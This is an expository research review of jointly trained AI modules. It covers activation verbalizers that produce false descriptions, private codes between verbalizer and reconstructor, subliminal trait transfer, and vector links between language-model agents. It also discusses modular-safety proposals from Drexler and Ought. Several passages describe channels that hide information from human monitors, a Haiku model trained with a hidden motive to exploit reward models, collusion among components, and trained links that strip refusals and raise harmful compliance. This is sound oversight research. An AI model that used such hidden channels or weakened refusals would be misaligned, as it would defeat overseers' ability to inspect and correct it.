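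In experiments on the released Qwen system, Denamganaï gave the reconstructor the verbalizer's description of an activation and descriptions of activations from other conversations. The activation's own description produced the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. He then compared that description with versions in which another model had made one claim false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original description gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, where chance would give 50%. On average, a false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees and a light paraphrase increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to truth.

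These figures are valid only if the verbalizer's original description was true, which is often doubtful. They also cover only claims about the conversation, but auditors care most about claims that nobody can check against a text, such as claims about what a model intends.

Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the same system, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. He treats that figure as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive, and he thinks many of the specific facts were missing from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that, for Claude Opus 4.6, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

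### Private codes in small models

To find out whether joint training can create a code, Dingeto trained small language models on stories in which he knew every fact. The stories were made from a template, and each had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He then trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor on the activations, starting from correct descriptions. In one story Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the verbalizer placed her at a market with a mirror. The reconstruction was still very good, and it became worse when Dingeto replaced "market" or "mirror" with other words, which showed that the reconstructor relied on these false details.

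Such codes developed in all five runs with standard training. To check that they were private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to another reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. For the parts of the story affected by a code, the share of words that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, though true words still mattered. An independent reconstructor can therefore expose a code that might survive paraphrasing.

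The experiment shows that starting with correct supervised training does not always prevent such codes. It used tiny models and a fixed vocabulary, so it does not show that Anthropic's systems contain them.

### Rewarding true claims and changing the target

To make the descriptions more accurate, Bazzani and Mossing had a judge model compare each one with the text, and they added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims but became vague. For an announcement of a Korean language event, it described an "academic event or presentation" that was "likely" at a university. Applying the reward only for 50 extra steps at the end worked better. Accuracy improved substantially with little added vagueness, and the only clear drawback was that the system became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers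 had artificially added to the activations. The judge can check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so the reward does not directly improve claims about the model's hidden reasoning.

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for making claims the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose, but mainly because the verbalizer combined its sentences differently, and a separate audit found no improvement. He then changed the target model. His method, RECAP, trains the target together with simple linear predictors that must recover chosen facts from its activations, which keeps those facts easy to extract. With RECAP, new verbalizers in the story experiments stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared.

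The gain was smaller on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, where the share of the verbalizer's stated words that were in the text rose from 6% to 44%. A separate linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could check these claims much more reliably than the verbalizer could make them. RECAP protects only facts chosen beforehand, and most of its benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. It also requires developers to alter the model they want to inspect.

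### Subliminal learning

The verbalizer, the reconstructor and the target all start as copies of one model. Research on subliminal learning raises the question of whether related models can exchange information that other readers would miss. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published their work in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the design. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it generates something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, then trains on these numbers. The data never explicitly mention cats, but the student sometimes acquires the trait, and may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

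In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, traits generally passed only between models with the same base model, meaning the same parameters before the teacher acquired its trait. A short calculation shows why this could matter. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's parameters after a small change that gives it the trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

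Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap cannot be negative, whatever the inputs are about. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore tends to make the student more like the teacher in general, including in its liking for cats. If the student starts from different parameters, its derivatives differ and the overlap can have either sign. The calculation covers only small changes to the parameters, so it does not directly explain cases where the teacher got its trait from an instruction.

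Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's parameters. The paper also notes that other researchers had found the effect in several models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B.

The replication on Qwen2.5-7B suggested subliminal signals as a possible reason why false descriptions worked, but this is only a hypothesis for natural language autoencoders. In subliminal learning, a student trains to produce the teacher's text and acquires one lasting trait from many examples, whereas the reconstructor trains to produce activations and has to recover something different from each description. Claude, which is unrelated to Qwen, wrote the false summaries for the supervised start, so a shared base model cannot explain what the reconstructor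 learned from them. A shared base model could matter only later, when a Qwen verbalizer writes for a Qwen reconstructor.

Shared parameters do have one effect that Anthropic has used. Its researchers tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score AI answers. They built the verbalizer from this same model and trained it only on generic text, yet its descriptions sometimes named the invented study from which the model had learned about these flaws. Anthropic reports that automated auditors without access to the model's training data found its hidden motivation 12–15% of the time when they had such descriptions, and less than 3% of the time when they did not.

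The same result makes it harder to tell where a description comes from. The verbalizer had inherited knowledge of the invented study in its parameters, so it could have mentioned the study without finding it in the activation. It would then have bypassed the activation, much as the reader model bypassed the retrieved passage by answering from memory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer may infer things the activation does not contain, and they recommend confirming its descriptions by other methods.

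## Teams of language models connected by trained links

A natural language autoencoder turns a model's internal vectors into text that people can read. Other researchers are doing the opposite, replacing the text passed between language models with vectors. Many systems divide a task among several language models, each passing a written message to the next. For example, a planner may propose steps, a critic may comment on them, and a solver may write the answer. As Deng, Liu and Zhu note in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), every deployed system of this kind still communicates in text, so the vector links described below are research prototypes.

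### Why developers want to replace the text

Text is a slow way for models to communicate, because the sender has to generate its message one token at a time and the receiver has to process every token again. Text also loses detail. Liu's *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of 18 systems, estimates that a single token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits. The internal state behind that token can hold more than 40,000 bits, and can represent the alternatives the model considered and how likely each one was.

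These figures describe raw capacity, but a message can have many tokens, and the receiver may not use the extra capacity. *The Latent Bridge* (2026) describes a link for agents that play video games. On Ms. Pac-Man, the agent scored 628 when the link sent 8 vectors at a time, but only 296 with 4 vectors and 259 with 16. Liu also points out that vectors save time only if setting up the transfer, then sending, converting and inserting the vectors, takes less time than writing and rereading the text.

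The third reason matters most for joint training: gradients can pass through vectors but not through words.

### What passes between the models and what trains

Some systems pass on hidden states, which are activations like those a verbalizer describes. Others pass on stored attention states. In each attention layer, a language model computes two vectors for every token, a key k and a value v. When it processes a new token, it computes a query q, compares q with all the earlier keys and takes a weighted average of their values. The weights are

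softmax(q · k / √d)

where d is the length of a key and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The model stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is the KV cache. If a developer places the sender's cache in front of the receiver's own, the receiver can attend to the sender's text as if it had processed that text itself.

The systems differ in which parts are trained. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) train the language models as well as the connection between them. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) train only the connections.

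| System | What passes | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | The whole cache | Nothing |
| KVComm | The cache from selected layers | Nothing, but calibration examples determine the layers |
| C2C | The cache, through a learned converter | The converter |
| Huzaifa and colleagues | Hidden states, through a learned link | The link |
| Interlat (Du and colleagues) | Hidden states from the last layer | The receiver and an adapter, then a separate sender |
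| DiffMAS | The whole cache | Small LoRA matrices added to a frozen model |

Interlat shows how much help a receiver may need to learn from vectors. One model plans simulated household tasks and another carries them out. The receiver trains on

task loss + λ_S · separation loss + λ_A · alignment loss

The separation loss rewards the receiver for responding differently to the right message and to a message from another task. The alignment loss keeps the receiver's predictions close to those it would make from the written plan, which stops it from satisfying the separation loss by producing odd words. For about the first 2,000 steps, the receiver responded to right and wrong messages the same way, then quickly learned to tell them apart. Without the separation loss, it ignored the message vectors and relied on the task description, and its success rate on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 58.8%.

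Du and colleagues then froze the receiver and trained a new sender to produce shorter messages. With eight vectors per message, the success rate was 66.4%, and producing a message took 0.20 seconds instead of 9.19. A model fine-tuned on written plans succeeded 67.1% of the time. On a mathematics benchmark, written reasoning scored 38.4% and full-length vector messages scored 36.9%.

Replacing text with vectors also makes modules harder to swap, because any language model can read text, but usually only the model that produced the vectors, or a close relative, can use them. Deng and colleagues tested this by giving a receiver a passage with the answer blanked out, along with the cache of a copy that had processed the full passage. When they added this cache to the receiver's own, it could often find the answer, even without training.

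However, similar vectors were not interchangeable. The receiver got 66.5% of questions right with the correct keys, but none when Deng and colleagues replaced them with the most similar keys it had produced on other texts. The softmax weights each key relative to the others, so a small change can shift the receiver's attention to different tokens. Every attempt to share states between different model families failed. An adapter trained once worked with senders it hadn't been trained with, but only if their internal states were close to the receiver's.

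Training on teammates' messages can also matter. *HyLaT* (2026) combines text and vectors. Its models produced badly formatted output 22% of the time when they had not trained on each other's messages. The links in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) are trained for one task, and reusing them on other tasks brought no detectable benefit at first.

### DiffMAS

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate*, set out to train a whole team through its shared cache. Their system, DiffMAS, has a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, all of them the same language model with different prompts. Each of the first three adds vectors to a shared cache instead of writing text. The solver receives the question and the cache, and training minimises

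−log p(correct solution | question, prompts, cache)

The table gives accuracy for teams built from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions. The last column is for a text team whose model Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on the same examples.

| Test | One model | Text team | LatentMAS | DiffMAS | Fine-tuned text team |
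|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.9% | 43.4% | 45.5% | 60.1% | 53.5% |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the rise from 50.0% to 76.7% means 23 correct answers instead of 15. The fine-tuned text team also solved 23, so this test gives no evidence that the vectors helped. On GPQA-Diamond, DiffMAS scored 16.7 points more than the ordinary text team, but fine-tuning alone raised the text team's score by 10.1 points, leaving a gap of 6.6 points, or 13 questions. With a larger 32-billion-parameter model, DiffMAS beat the single model by only 3.3 points on AIME 2024 and 4.2 on GPQA-Diamond.

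The AIME 2024 score also varied erratically with the number of steps of vectors each agent added. It was 76.7% with 10 steps, 63.3% with 40, 73.3% with 100 and 63.3% with 200. Much of this variation may be noise, because with 30 problems chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 8 points. The main result matches the best of the six settings tried on this test.

The paper is also unclear about which agents learned. Yu and colleagues froze the original model and trained only LoRA matrices. In the caption of their main diagram, they write that only the solver's matrices change and that the earlier agents run without gradient updates. Elsewhere they write that gradients pass back through all the agents, so that the earlier ones learn what to put in the cache. The senders and receiver were trained jointly only if the second description is correct.

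There was little training in either case. The models went through 210 mathematics problems once, and the researchers combined the gradients of 64 batches before each update, which allows at most four updates. The researchers measured the accuracy and stability of the answers but not the contents of the cache, so the experiment can't show whether those contents drifted.

The same comparison shows that a trained link can ruin performance on tasks unlike those it was trained on. C2C's converter was trained mainly on general instructions, and a team using it solved none of the AIME math problems.

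### Links trained on harmless data

Huzaifa and colleagues froze every language model and trained only the links. A link is a small network f that takes up to 80 hidden states h from the sender and turns them into vectors z = f(h), which have the same size as the receiver's word vectors. The receiver gets z along with the original question q. Training adjusts the link to minimise

−log p(y | q, z)

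where y is the reference answer. The gradient passes through the frozen receiver and changes only the link. The training set contained 1,904 examples of mathematical reasoning and no harmful material.

The researchers then tested how often the teams fulfilled harmful requests from four standard sets. The table gives the average score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more harmful compliance. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems.

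| Arrangement | Harmful compliance, text | Harmful compliance, links | MATH500, text | MATH500, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models in a row | 4.4 | 31.1 | 51.5% | 65.3% |
| Three models in a row | 3.2 | 31.7 | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 | 80.6% | 76.8% |

Average compliance rose in all three arrangements, although in the third it fell on one of the four sets, from 18.8 to 11.8. All three teams also became faster, and their accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose, so a developer who checked only speed and accuracy would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

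In the two-model team, the trained link mainly changed how the receiver began its answers. The probability that the receiver would begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal was 0.84 with text messages and 0.29 with the trained link. It was 0.82 for the receiver alone and 0.94 with an untrained link, so the drop came from training the link rather than from inserting vectors.

The receiver could still refuse. When Huzaifa and colleagues forced its reply to begin with "I", the harmful compliance score fell from 31.1 to 9.6. It fell to 3.7 with "No", 1.6 with "Sorry", and zero with a five-token refusal. They connect this to earlier evidence that a model's safety behaviour often depends on the first few tokens of its answer. They suggest that training rewarded the link for completing tasks and did not reward it for preserving refusals. Every training example called for an answer, so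 an input that pushed the receiver towards answering could lower the loss, and no example penalised the same push on a harmful request.

The training method made a large difference. Links trained by reinforcement learning on the same harmless data gave harmful compliance of 7.9, 19.6 and 5.7 in the three arrangements, and the last figure is lower than the text team's 12.5. These links also gave higher accuracy on MATH500 than the links trained on reference answers. A possible reason for the difference in compliance, which the paper doesn't test, is that reinforcement learning compares several of the receiver's own answers to the same question. If none of them begins with a refusal, the comparison does little to train the link to make refusals less likely, whereas training on reference answers pushes the link towards a particular opening every time.

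In the translation game, joint training changed the translators, so an engineer could have detected the drift by testing the sender alone. Here every language model kept its parameters, so each would have scored the same as before on any test taken alone. The team still behaved differently because a link can give the receiver vectors that correspond to no word, and ordinary text tests never include such vectors. Freezing the models did not protect their safety behaviour, since the task loss could still shape their inputs.

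The models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and all the links were trained on mathematics. The team with the 8-billion-parameter receiver had the smallest rise, but it was also arranged differently, so the result doesn't show that larger models resist the effect. One reason to study small models is that researchers need access to a model's internal states, which companies don't provide for many of the strongest models.

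### Retraining the links

Huzaifa and colleagues also developed a repair that retrains the links while leaving the language models frozen. It uses 300 steps of reinforcement learning, half on harmful requests and half on mathematics problems. On harmful requests, the reward is higher for replies that open with a refusal and lower for those with harmful content, as scored by another model. Scoring the whole reply discourages the receiver from apologising and then complying. On mathematics problems, the reward is for correct answers.

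They tested the repair only on links they had deliberately made unsafe, not on the harmlessly trained links in the table. It reduced average harmful compliance from 70.3 to 4.8, compared with 27.9 for the harmlessly trained links. Accuracy after the repair was almost the same as with the harmlessly trained links on MATH500 (67.4%), but lower on GPQA-Diamond (33.6% compared with 36.4%).

Two of the four safety tests overlapped with the repair. The harmful requests used for retraining came from AdvBench, which was also a test set, and the model that scored harmful content was the official judge for another, StrongREJECT. On the other two sets, the repaired teams scored between 0 and 17.4, so the improvement extended beyond the overlapping tests. Mathematics and science questions don't test whether the repaired teams had begun to refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

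### What people can still inspect

Written messages between models also serve as a log. An engineer can find the step where a plan went wrong, and a safety monitor can check what the planner told the solver. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes this as a service to bystanders that disappears when agents communicate in vectors. A text log can be inaccurate because the meaning of the text can drift, but people can at least start by reading it. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* warns that vectors may contain sensitive information even though people can't read them.

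Researchers can test a link they can't read by changing what passes through it. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026), Cheng, Das and Ramnath replaced a team's cache with one from another example, with zeros or with random numbers. They gave the sender a list of made-up names and code words, then asked the receiver a multiple-choice question about the list. With LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered 100% of the questions correctly, compared with 23–25% when the sender's list didn't contain the answer. When the receiver got the cache from another example, about 64% of its answers matched that example, so the cache clearly carried the information and the receiver used it.

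With C2C's trained converter, by contrast, the receiver answered correctly about 23% of the time whether it was given the correct cache or one from another example, but only 6% of the time when the cache contained zeros. The converter therefore had a large effect on the receiver but transmitted no detectable information about the list. This test covered one released version and one kind of secret, so C2C may transmit other information. The result still shows that a link can change a receiver's behaviour regardless of the content of the sender's message, and a readable transcript of that message would not reveal this effect.

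The same distinction matters for claims that vector messages improve reasoning. On a test of medical questions that the receiver could often answer by itself, replacing LatentMAS's cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another example's cache lowered it by only 0.4. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found that LatentMAS raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one mathematics benchmark by 15.0 points, and still raised it by 8.3 points when the message came from a different problem.

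Swapping messages shows how much their content matters but doesn't reveal what they mean. Zhang and Emu test whether a message contains a chosen fact, such as whether the sender's own answer was correct. This test can find only facts that someone thought to look for, and finding one doesn't prove that the receiver uses it. Du and colleagues plotted Interlat's messages and found that they grouped by task, which reveals far less than a readable plan would. A verbalizer like Anthropic's could in principle describe the vectors in words, with the same risk of false descriptions.

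HyLaT keeps some of the exchange in text. When its developers made the trained models write everything out, accuracy rose slightly, but the teams became slower and used many more tokens. Liu recommends hybrid designs of this kind for systems that people need to audit, with a short written statement tied to the accompanying vectors. The statement then has to match the vectors, and Liu cites recent evidence that checking only the text can miss tampering with the cache. Digital signatures can detect changes in transit but not a harmful message from a legitimate sender.

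## Proposals to build advanced AI from separate, inspectable parts

Developers usually divide a system into modules to make it easier to build. Some researchers favor modules for a different reason. They expect very capable AI to be safer if it consists of parts with known jobs than if it is one large system that nobody can see into. Eric Drexler made a book-length case for this in 2019, and the research lab Ought made a related one in 2022. Both arguments concern future systems and rest on reasoning rather than new experiments. They also depend on module boundaries holding in systems far more capable than a map translator or a voice assistant.

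### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task and together can do whatever a general agent could. He argues against the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation system that was better than any human and knew a great deal about the world would still be a service. Developing new services is also a service, so the collection can grow without any system that rebuilds itself.

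The parts include systems for vision, planning and language, and others that criticise proposals or predict what people would approve of. Drexler assumes that neural networks and their internal vectors may stay opaque, and he doesn't require the messages between parts to be readable. Developers would keep the parts separate by controlling what information each one receives, what it trains on and what it remembers between tasks. They could also monitor what passes between the parts, test each part alone, and reuse the reliable ones elsewhere.

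Limits on information have an advantage over readable messages, because they work whatever code the modules use. A component cannot pass on information that it doesn't have. Let s be a secret, x everything the component receives and z its message. If z depends on s only through x, then

I(s; z) ≤ I(s; x)

where I is mutual information. If x contains nothing about s, neither does z, and no relabelling or faint signal can change that. But a component's parameters can also hold information, so Drexler requires the secret to be absent during training as well as in use. Joint training makes this harder to ensure, because a loss on the final answers gives every module some information about those answers. The limit is also no help when a module needs the information for its own job. CycleGAN's first generator had to receive the whole photograph to draw the map, so it had the whole photograph to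 hide.

Drexler also suggests that a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource will not develop the same capability itself, so people can see when it uses that capability. The question-answering networks are a partial counterexample, since their count module learned to recognise objects although a find module existed to do that. The counterexample is only partial because Drexler limits his claim to "appropriate optimization pressures", and the find module was still learning, so it was hardly an efficient resource.

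Drexler allows that some components may be untrustworthy, so he would have several systems propose answers and others criticise them. Any one critic could then expose a deception. He argues that collusion is harder when there are many components with different histories and opposing objectives, and when they keep no memory from one problem to the next. Joint training on a single final score works against this by giving the components a shared history and objective. CycleGAN's two generators developed a common code without any intention to deceive, and a discriminator trained to detect flaws in their images did not catch it. That discriminator was a single critic with a narrow task, whereas Drexler proposes many different critics.

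### From services to roles

In 2023, after large language models arrived, Drexler recast the proposal as "open agencies", in which people guide AI systems that plan and carry out the work. Drexler's *Role Architectures* (2023) proposes that language models play different roles in separate, limited tasks, and argues that even poorly aligned models could be useful in such a structure.

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which appeared by January 2026, is a recent proposal of this kind. In it, competing models draft plans and criticise each other's. People choose a plan with advice from AI systems on its problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out limited tasks with fixed authority and budgets, while monitors report problems so that people can revise the plan. Drexler takes this structure from human organisations, which build spacecraft that no single person fully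 understands. The structure is meant to make the whole system trustworthy without requiring any individual component to be reliable.

This version depends more than the 2019 one did on readable messages with fixed meanings, because people can choose between plans only if they can read them. Critics can object to a bad plan, but a shift in what its words mean is harder to catch. If developers train the planner and the executor together until both use "a small test" to mean a full launch, the plan would look sound to the critics and to the people choosing. Only a monitor that watches what the executor does could detect the difference.

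*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) objects that the original report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Two services adapted from the same model share most of their training history, and Drexler lists shared training history among the conditions that make collusion easier. A commenter on the post thinks that AI is moving towards one huge system that acts as a unit. Drexler disagrees. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), he concedes that the technology developed very differently from what he expected, but finds that his abstract model still fits it well. By 2026 he was writing that multi-component systems had become dominant. Both sides can be partly right, because one model can fill every role in a system of many parts, as in the DiffMAS teams.

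### Ought's case for supervising the process

Ought, which built a research assistant called Elicit, wanted developers to train each step of a task on how well it does its own job. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) calls this process-based and contrasts it with outcome-based training, in which the whole system learns from final results. A system that answers questions by searching the web could be built in either way, or in a mixture of the two:

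| Approach | How the system trains |
|---|---|
| Process-based | Separate networks write search queries, pick out relevant extracts and summarise long answers. Each learns from human examples or feedback on its own step. |
| In between | The steps are the same, but the query writer learns whichever queries lead to highly rated final answers, as in OpenAI's WebGPT. |
| Outcome-based | One network learns to turn questions into answers, perhaps with a search component trained along with it. |

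In the process-based version, the parts pass each other readable queries, extracts and answers, and training them separately keeps them distinct. Ought expects each part to have a role that people can understand without studying the rest, and expects no part to learn to game a measure of the final result. Ought places Drexler's services midway between process-based and outcome-based systems, because each service has a clear role but is trained on outcomes.

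Ought uses MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, as a warning example. One of its networks turns observations into an internal state, another predicts the next state after a move, and a third predicts the value of a state and the best moves. The three train together to choose winning moves and to be consistent with each other, so the internal states need not describe anything a player would recognise, even though the second network looks like a model of the game.

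In the voice assistant example, joint training did not favour "six" over "sick" once the understanding module treated both words as six. Under process supervision, a judge scores the transcript itself, so training still favours the right word, however the next module interprets it. The recogniser also gains nothing by hiding information for the next module. Adding a transcription penalty to joint training is a weaker safeguard, because in the two-bit example a small enough leak still gave a net benefit at any fixed penalty weight.

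Process supervision still has gaps. A judge can reward only what looks right to it, and separately trained modules can accidentally leak information, as the digit classifier did when its scores for "four" helped another network tell odd digits from even ones.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) found that a model trained to score solutions was much more reliable when it learned from judgements of each step. OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics. The result supports checking steps, but it doesn't test boundaries between modules because the steps were parts of a written solution. Training can also change how well a model's written reasoning reflects what determines its answer, so approving the text does not guarantee that the process behind the answer is sound.

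According to a January 2025 update to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, people now also call the idea MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer thinks about a step's long-term effects before approving it, but training never rewards the step for what it later leads to.

### The argument from competitive pressure

Ought identifies joint training as the main threat to its proposal. Developers can start with meaningful parts, then train them all together to improve the whole system's performance. Ought thinks this would almost always raise measured performance, but that it "messes with the meaning of the components", and soon nobody can interpret them in isolation.

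In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) accepts modular AI in itself but objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, each module's role and interfaces. He expects this to be "very uncompetitive" with learning them freely, because people don't know the best internal structures for thinking and end-to-end training was already beating hand-designed approaches on simpler tasks. He adds that many tasks are hard to divide. While writing his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and kept revising it, and he doesn't see how separate services for understanding and writing would share that work. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

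In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern addresses the related question of whether AI that only gives advice can compete with AI that acts. One of his arguments is about speed. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, no improvement to the rest can make it more than twice as fast. If the rest becomes 100 times faster, the person accounts for 99% of the remaining time, and the incentive to remove the person is enormous. This argument applies to any design in which people must read messages before the system continues, but not to automatic checks that are fast enough or to logs that people read afterwards.

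Gwern also argues that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to take no action except giving advice. Joint training has a similar argument in its favour. Let θ₀ and φ₀ be the parameters of two separately trained modules and L the task loss. Then

min L(θ, φ) ≤ L(θ₀, φ₀)

because the minimum covers all possible parameters, including θ₀ and φ₀. The best joint system therefore cannot be worse than the separate one on the task loss. But the inequality says nothing about whether training will find that system, or how it will perform on anything the loss leaves out. In the translation game, constrained systems outperformed the unconstrained one. Gwern's version has a condition too, since the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act.

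Agency and modularity are different properties, although his essay is often cited against modular designs. An agent can consist of separately trained modules, and a pipeline trained end to end may only give advice. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and that companies want this because their customers do. That is evidence of commercial pressure towards agents, but it isn't evidence against modular designs, since agents may or may not have clear internal boundaries.

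### Replies to the argument

Drexler accepts that end-to-end training is powerful and expects developers to use it inside individual services. He doubts that it is a good way to build everything at once, because a system that holds conversations, drives cars and does research has no obvious single objective. Separate training can prepare a component for cases that are rare in a given application. Children chasing balls are rare on roads but common on playgrounds, so a model of human behaviour trained in many settings could help a car more than one trained only on driving. Developers can improve such a component once and use it in many systems.

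The part of this reply about a single objective has not held up well. Drexler pointed to the difficulty of transferring skills even between similar games, but a single language model now converses, translates and writes software. The argument for reuse still holds if a component's messages keep their meaning, but joint training in one product can make the component useless in another.

Drexler also argues that human oversight is a source of value. People who commission a design want to guide it, so finding out what they want is part of the service. Ngo replies that oversight stays valuable only while people contribute something. A company has little reason to keep a human chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. Ought's economic argument doesn't depend on people being better than AI. End-to-end training needs a final result to learn from. A forecast of a vaccine's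 effects over several decades can't be checked in time, so a developer has to judge the reasoning instead. This gives process-based systems an advantage on long-term forecasting and policy, but not on tasks where feedback is quick and easy to get.

Finally, modules trained jointly sometimes fail to learn. Glasmachers showed this in 2017 with very small modules that only had to copy one of ten symbols from input to output through a narrow middle layer. One module learned easily. Each module added to the chain made training take about ten times longer, and with five modules, 8 of 10 runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations. When he stacked four of these modules on a network that normally recognised handwritten digits with 99.3% accuracy, the combined network learned nothing. Until some of the modules work, the corrections that reach the others are almost meaningless.

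In another test, one module learned how a simulated robot's moves changed its position while another learned to plan five moves. When the modules trained at the same time, they succeeded in only 47 of 100 runs. In the rest, the robot ended up turning on the spot, which avoided penalties. Training the first module on random moves and then training the planner solved the problem.

Glasmachers admits that his examples are somewhat contrived, and they provide little evidence about joint fine-tuning, which starts from modules that already work. The translation agents and the teams of language models showed no such breakdown in training. More recent results are mixed. *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* favours training the speech encoder separately first, and *Memory Intelligence Agent* trains its modules in turn, much as Glasmachers recommended. However, DiffMAS's trained vectors did somewhat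 better than a fine-tuned text team on science questions.

A theorem in Langford's lecture *Modular Learning* shows that, if a standard encryption method is unbreakable, a computer can feasibly learn some tasks only by training directly on the right subproblems. This supports supervising intermediate steps, but a jointly trained system could use the same supervision, so the theorem doesn't show that modules must be trained separately.

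### Choosing joint training and keeping boundaries

People in this debate often conflate whether developers will choose joint training with whether the boundaries between modules will hold if they do. Ngo's argument is mainly about the first question, and Ought's remark about the meaning of components is about the second.

Experiments can measure how much performance joint training adds on a particular task, but companies' decisions also depend on the consequences of failures, laws, customers and habit. Ought notes that leading laboratories had better tools for training on outcomes, and a research culture that favoured this approach even where it worked worse. Under similar pressures, Tesla gave up its modular design, while Waymo kept part of its own.

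Researchers can directly test whether a boundary holds in an existing system. They can swap a message, replace a module or measure what leaks, before and after joint training. It is harder to generalize from small systems to the far more capable ones that Drexler and Ought have in mind, because modules in those systems may find codes that current tests miss.

Experiments can also measure how much performance a system loses when a boundary is protected, which affects whether developers choose to protect it. The translation agents' constraints did not reduce performance, so a developer had no reason to remove them. In the question-splitting system, holding the larger model to its role could remove most of the gain in accuracy, and a company in a competitive market might well refuse to accept that loss.

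## What the cases share and where they differ

All seven experimental cases involve a boundary that the task loss protected only partly or not at all.

| Case | Interface | Guarantee expected | Parts trained | What happened | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image translation | Generated map | People can see what the map conveys | Both generators | A faint pattern hid the photograph | Noise, filters or a separate route, each only partly |
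| Translation agents | English sentence | Readable English with its usual meaning | Sender and receiver | English score fell from 27 to 12 | Rewards for fluency and for matching a picture; repeated relearning |
| Concept bottlenecks | Values of named concepts | Each value carries only its concept | Concept and label predictors | Values carried extra information about the label | Separate training on true concepts; rounding |
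| Named modules | Probabilities for boxes or words | Each module does the step it is named for | All modules | Right answers came from wrong steps | Simpler modules; labelled outputs |
| Perception with fixed rules | Named concepts | Names match what is in the image | Perception network only | Right answers came from wrong names | Labelled examples of every concept; extra tasks |
| Describing internal states | English description | Readable and true | Verbalizer and reconstructor | Text stayed readable, but many claims were false | Supervised start; brief reward for true claims |
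| Linked language models | Vectors | Each model behaves as it did when tested | Only the links, in the safety experiment | Harmful compliance rose from 4 to 31 out of 100 in a two-model team | Retraining the links |

### Four kinds of failure

Extra information gets into a message when the final result depends on something the intended message leaves out and the interface has room for it. A penalty on visible changes, such as CycleGAN's discriminator or a concept loss, makes the signal fainter without removing the training incentive to send it. Joint training leads the sender to add such information, but a receiver can also use information that is there by accident, as when a frozen classifier's scores for "four" helped another network tell odd digits from even ones.

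The meaning of a message changes for a different reason. Many codes give an equally low task loss, so the loss doesn't keep the modules on any one code, and other influences determine which one they end up with. In the translation game, these included noisy updates and a reward that ignored length. In the systems that describe internal states, false summaries in the starting data had a lasting effect. Meaning can change even if the receiver doesn't adapt. The driving network could report pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians because the fixed rules receiving its output treat the two alike.

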